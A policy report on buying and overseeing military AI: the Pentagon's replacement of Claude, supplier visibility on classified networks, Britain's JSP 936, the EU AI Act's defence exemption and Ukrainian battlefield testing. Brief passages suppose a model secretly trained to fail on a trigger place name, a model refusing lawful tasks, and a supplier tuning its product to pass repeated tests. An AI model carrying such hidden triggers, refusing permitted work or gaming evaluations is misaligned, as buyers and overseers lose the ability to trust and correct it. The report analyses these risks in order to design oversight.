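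Both courts can be right about the technology, because one described a version already in use and the other described one that did not yet exist. How much testing helps depends on which fault the buyer fears. As in weapons trials, a test of 300 typical requests would probably reveal a version that wrongly refuses 1% of requests, but it would have only about a 3% chance of revealing one that wrongly refuses 1 in 10,000. If a developer secretly trained the model to fail when a request contains a particular place name, testers would probably find this only if they used that name.

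OpenAI and Google, whose models replaced Claude, also train their models to refuse some requests, and their engineers could hide a fault just as easily. Agreeing to "any lawful use" does not change how a model behaves, so a model that has learned to refuse a task may still refuse it. The government came close to admitting this in a court filing, which said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

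A buyer's best protection is probably control over when it changes versions. The Pentagon has this control, as the Northern District of California found. It can run a new model beside the old one for a few weeks, give both the same requests and investigate any differences. An armed force can keep an old model long enough to make that comparison, although the D.C. majority is right that nobody can keep one for ever. The force can also keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first one refuses.

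### The end of Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon kept removing Claude while the courts considered the case. Michael said in June that the removal was about two-thirds complete, and MeriTalk reported a deadline of 29 September for the rest. By early October the Pentagon was telling the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and had removed Claude from Maven. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were among the replacements on classified networks.

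Michael said that the change was causing minimal disruption. Even if he is right, only new tests can show whether the new models summarise intelligence or suggest courses of action as accurately as Claude did.

The D.C. ruling bars Claude from Pentagon work, including contractors' work for the department, but not from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed it as still open in mid-November. Lin's ruling also stands. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises that contractors must still treat the ban as active, because her ruling does not affect the designation under the 2018 law.

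Anthropic's two limits no longer restrict anything the Pentagon does, since they applied only to Claude. A statute would cover every model the department buys. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would put part of the limit on autonomous weapons into law. For domestic surveillance, the nearest substitute is the clause in OpenAI's contract, which OpenAI and the Pentagon could remove without anyone else's approval.

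### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Even while Anthropic's limits were in force, the company had no direct way of knowing whether the Pentagon followed them. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the prompts that military users typed. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything.

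In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the strike on the Minab school, and that such a use would not have broken the company's limits. The first statement fits the evidence in court. The second matters more for oversight. People approved the strike, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons did not apply to it, and Anthropic's contract would have given it no grounds to object even if it had been able to read every prompt.

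A supplier without records has to ask others what happened, as Anthropic did when it asked a contractor about the Venezuelan operation. Michael then listed that question among his reasons for calling the company a risk. Employees of the next supplier will probably be slower to ask.

Other companies may know more than the developer. Palantir, which connected Claude to military data, presumably knows which tools used the model and what they were for. But Palantir did not set the limits, and it has little reason to report a valued customer to one of its suppliers.

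The risk scores could be used for a better arrangement. If someone keeps them inside the government's systems, an inspector general with the right clearance could read the highest-scoring prompts each month, look up what the users did with the answers, and tell the supplier only whether the department had kept to the contract. The inspector would review uses after the fact, so commanders would not have to wait for permission and the supplier would have no veto. The contract would have to specify how long the logs are kept, which office reads them and what happens after a breach. It would also need limits precise enough for the inspector to judge a prompt against them, and "lawful" is not precise enough unless the inspector can also read the legal opinions behind it.

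## British and European rules for military and dual-use AI

Britain relies mostly on rules for its defence ministry's own staff, whereas Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of AI from outside. The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936. Since November 2024 it has applied to defence projects that include AI, from software that suggests battle plans to language models for personnel work. It does not cover web search or low-risk office assistants.

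JSP 936 separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, which makes it firmer than the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that can't yet comply are told to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### Buying software that flags vehicles

Suppose the British Army wants software that flags military vehicles in drone video, and a company already sells a version that helps road authorities spot stalled cars. JSP 936 lists object detection for surveillance as in scope, so the project team would have these main duties:

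| Step | What the team does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name the people responsible | Identify the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer and the people answerable for each part of the work, such as the training data | Must |
| Take legal advice | Consult lawyers at the start and at relevant later stages | Must |
| Assess ethical risk | Identify everyone the software affects, including civilians and the targets of attacks | Must |
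| Define the conditions of use | State where the software is meant to work and how well | Must |
| Test | Keep training, test and verification data separate, and include unusual cases | Must |
| Document | Record where the data came from and list the model's known weaknesses | Must |
| Monitor | Check performance "at an appropriate rate", and retest old and new behaviour after updates | Must |
| Get an independent ethics check | Appoint an ethics manager and independent reviewers if the project is large or the risk significant | Should |
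| Secure rights | Consider access to data, algorithms and models for the life of the system | Should |

The senior officer oversees AI across the whole Army, including this project. Each year the Army's board must also send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, one of its most senior civil servants.

The project's risk rating determines who approves it. The team rates the risk by likelihood and impact on a five-level scale from minor to critical. The Army can approve a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk goes to a department-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee, and a critical one goes to the second permanent under secretary or, in exceptional cases, a minister. AI involved in the use of physical force gets special attention, but a team could describe the vehicle software as only surveillance.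 That description may soon be hard to defend because, as Goussac and Boulanin note, Britain plans a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from hours to minutes.

The rating covers *residual* risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. That assumption is optimistic. Suppose the software wrongly labels 50 civilian vehicles a month as military, and the plan relies on analysts to catch 90% of those errors. Five would remain, and the Army might rate that risk as moderate. If tired analysts catch only half, 25 remain, and the project should perhaps have gone to a higher level. An auditor should ask for evidence that the human check works before accepting the rating.

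Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 requires performance targets but doesn't set any. For software that replaces an existing method, it suggests showing that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Maven, which reportedly recognised tanks less often than soldiers did, would fail that comparison unless its speed counted in its favour.

The publication calls the gap between civilian and military conditions the "military delta". A team that buys a civilian robot or autonomous system must identify this gap and test how far performance drops. The passage doesn't cover stand-alone software, but the vehicle detector has the same problem. Its training footage came from fixed cameras above clear roads, but the Army would use it on shaky video of trucks under camouflage nets.

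JSP 936 binds the Ministry of Defence's staff, so it applies to suppliers only through their contracts. The team must require the supplier to demonstrate its competence and, if the product contains other firms' software, to explain why that software can be trusted. If the product is foreign, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

Some of these rules would help investigators after a bad strike. For example, staff must label any document or image that AI helped to produce, whereas Israeli commanders reportedly received intelligence reports without such labels. But JSP 936 has no specific rule about logging what the software showed an analyst, which is one of the records investigators would need in the Minab case.

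### What the ministry has reported so far

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the fullest official account of JSP 936 in use. It summarises the senior officers' first annual statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The ministry described its implementation of JSP 936 as "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest difficulty across all the statements was a shortage of qualified people. Officers also wanted more consistent contract terms.

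This is weak evidence that the rules work, because the ministry was summarising its own officers' accounts. It published no figures for how many projects received each risk rating or how many were stopped. GAO at least published counts of officials' answers in its small survey of American projects. Outsiders also can't check how British teams rate risk. The risk-rating toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence AI teams.

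According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), the House of Commons Defence Committee found a similar shortage of expertise in 2025, concluding that AI specialists had limited influence on purchasing decisions.

The ministry has sped up its purchasing. In its 2024 procurement model, it set a maximum of three years for digital programmes and favoured delivering a basic version early, then improving it. In April 2026 it opened a three-month fast track for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. That was far too long for software, but three months leaves little time to discover gaps in a supplier's testing, such as test images taken only in sunny weather.

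The AI Model Arena, a ministry pilot that opened in November 2025 with the British company Advai, could help by testing models under realistic and hostile conditions before purchase. CSIS wants permanent funding for it and a defined way for staff to compare its test results with the models' performance in service. Without that comparison, the Army might know that the vehicle detector worked well in March but not notice that it had deteriorated by October.

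Contracts have also lagged behind policy. The ministry's standard terms on intellectual property suit patents, designs and technical documents, but were not written for training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. CSIS proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and weights in case the supplier fails or refuses access. It also proposes that contracts specify when someone must decide whether to retrain a model, and name that person. An investigator could then examine the stored copy and ask the named person why they had left a deteriorating model in use.

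Suppliers have some guidance on what evidence to prepare. The law firm Burges Salmon points them to the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, from the ministry's Defence AI Centre. But CSIS says the centre still needs to publish the minimum evidence required at each level of risk.

### Fifty paragraphs on ethics, three on law

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, complain that JSP 936's section on ethics and law devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and only three to law. The document then has a section on ethics governance but none on legal governance.

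Counting paragraphs somewhat overstates the problem, because much of the "ethics" concerns testing and reliability, which lawyers also need, and the ministry has other channels for legal advice. The omission still matters, as the vehicle detector shows. Sari and Evans distinguish factual determinations, such as recognising a type of vehicle, from legal ones, such as deciding that it is a lawful target. A military ambulance is a military vehicle, so the software could correctly flag it, but the law of war normally protects it from attack. An engineer who reads JSP 936 would learn to measure the error rate but would find nothing about labelling ambulances separately.

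Companies develop much of this technology before the ministry asks for it, and the law of war doesn't oblige them to make their products comply. The ministry may therefore discover a legal fault only when a product is nearly finished, and then have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law demands of AI and tell companies early. That seems cheap compared with the sums involved, which include up to £750 million for a partnership with Palantir.

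### Three formulas for human control

Britain requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) will instead "preserve individual accountability" for decisions made with AI, according to the department's web page on AI.

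The British wording sounds the strictest because it covers an autonomous system's operation and effects as well as the decision to launch it. The practical difference may be small, since the ministry decides what human involvement suits the context. The Australian wording specifies who will answer for a mistake, but not what that person must do beforehand. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's model and has to ask a lawyer whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

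### The EU's exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves military AI to national governments. It does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, whatever type of organisation is involved, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian use must comply with the Act for the civilian use. If an army lends a military system to the police, even temporarily, the Act covers the police's use of it.

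The EU AI Act's exemption for defence also covers practices that the Act otherwise bans. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, as Clearview AI did. That ban would not apply to a system used only for defence.

The Act can still help a military buyer indirectly. Suppose a Dutch road authority uses the vehicle detector to spot stalled cars and warn approaching drivers, and the Dutch defence ministry then considers buying it. The Act treats AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic as "high-risk", so the company would have to compile a compliance file:

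| Part of the file | What the defence ministry may learn | What the file leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the images came from and how people labelled them | Camouflaged vehicles, wrecks and decoys |
| Accuracy | How often the software misses a stalled car | How often it mistakes a farm truck for an army truck |
| Robustness and security | How it copes with faults and hacking | An enemy who studies it and adapts |
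| Human oversight | How a road operator can override it | Whether an analyst with 20 seconds would do so |
| Risks | Foreseeable danger to drivers | Danger to civilians near a target |

The file, like civilian tests of language models, would probably be most useful for rejecting a product, for instance if it shows that the detector already fails in heavy rain on a Dutch motorway.

The ministry may not receive the whole file. Customers are entitled to instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits, but the full technical documentation is for regulators, so a military buyer would have to ask for it in the contract. For most high-risk uses, including road traffic, the company assesses its own compliance, so the file is not an independent audit. If the company sold the detector only for counting cars, the Act would probably not class it as high-risk, and the file might not exist.

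The Act's timetable is another complication. Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as language models, began in August 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on listed high-risk uses, such as road traffic, and August 2027 for those on AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A ministry should therefore confirm which date applies to its supplier and require the documents it needs in the contract, rather than assume they already exist.

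### Testing at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone much further than Britain in buying quickly because it is fighting for survival. It needed cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, and then AI to keep them flying when Russia jammed their links. A drone that spends a year in trials may be obsolete by the time it arrives because, as Goussac and Boulanin observe, an enemy's countermeasures can cancel an advantage within months.

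Units that buy directly from the Brave1 marketplace can drop a product that fails and order another. Brave1 also helps developers test new products in operations. Its suppliers must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but the government has said it does not intend to regulate defence AI. Battlefield feedback therefore seems to replace much of the testing done elsewhere.

For some questions, combat is a better test than any trial on a range, because the jamming is real, the enemy is trying to win, and soldiers have strong reason to report a drone that doesn't work. A unit that flies hundreds of missions a month soon learns how often its drones reach their targets.

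It learns much less about how often they hit the wrong thing. A drone whose module completes the attack after jamming may also lose its video link, so the operator often can't see what it struck. Feedback is therefore scarcest for the attacks that depend on the AI. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 such attacks, other drones happen to film 200 of them, and none of those 200 hits a civilian vehicle. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%, but only if the filmed attacks are typical, and they may well be the ones in clear weather over open ground.

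The test can also hurt people who did not agree to take part in it. That may be acceptable on a front line that nearly all civilians have fled, when the alternative is to defend it with too few shells. It would be much harder to justify in a town. Ukraine could reduce the risk by testing weapons before use, even briefly, to see whether they pick the wrong targets. It could leave tests of range, reliability and resistance to jamming for the front.

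Armed forces at peace should be careful about copying how fast Ukraine buys. Ukrainian units can correct a bad purchase within weeks because they use it every day. A British unit that buys software through the three-month procurement route may not use it in combat for years, so a fault could go unnoticed until a war begins. Frequent exercises, like those that shaped Maven, would partly make up for the lack of combat use.

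### Writing the test into the contract

Goussac and Boulanin want governments to turn their principles into explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards are hard to add to a finished design. The contract should state what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable if the product fails. It can also require the supplier to provide documents for legal reviews, including new reviews as the system changes. They recommend that governments remain able to verify suppliers' claims, through their own experts or trusted outside testers.

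A contract clause could apply the principle of reliability to the vehicle detector by requiring the software to label no more than 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, in images that the supplier has never seen. If the images are independent, a product with a true error rate of 2% has about a 1% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 0.5% will almost always pass. As in weapons trials, the ministry would have to repeat the test for each type of terrain. It would also need a second test for missed military vehicles.

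In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes excluding any product that fails legal criteria, then giving the remaining bidders credit for features such as auditability. Under a single overall score, a low price could compensate for a system's mistaking buses for tanks. Allenhöfer also wants contracts to oblige manufacturers to accept repeated weapons reviews and make the changes that reviewers require.

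The practical obstacles that Goussac and Boulanin name would affect even the simple clause above. Someone in the ministry has to know enough to write it, and Britain's senior officers report a shortage of such people. Because the models are opaque, testers can't tell from a pass why the software succeeded, and it may still fail on a vehicle unlike any in the test.

Developers also keep changing their models. The ministry could rerun the test after every update, but a supplier that sees detailed results each time can gradually tune its product to the test images. Someone would have to keep collecting and labelling new images, which is slow, dull work that staff on a rushed programme will be tempted to skip.

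Commercial secrecy is less of a problem for the test itself, because the ministry can run it without seeing the supplier's code. But the test can't show where the training images came from or whether anyone tampered with them. The ministry needs the right to inspect the supplier's records to check both.
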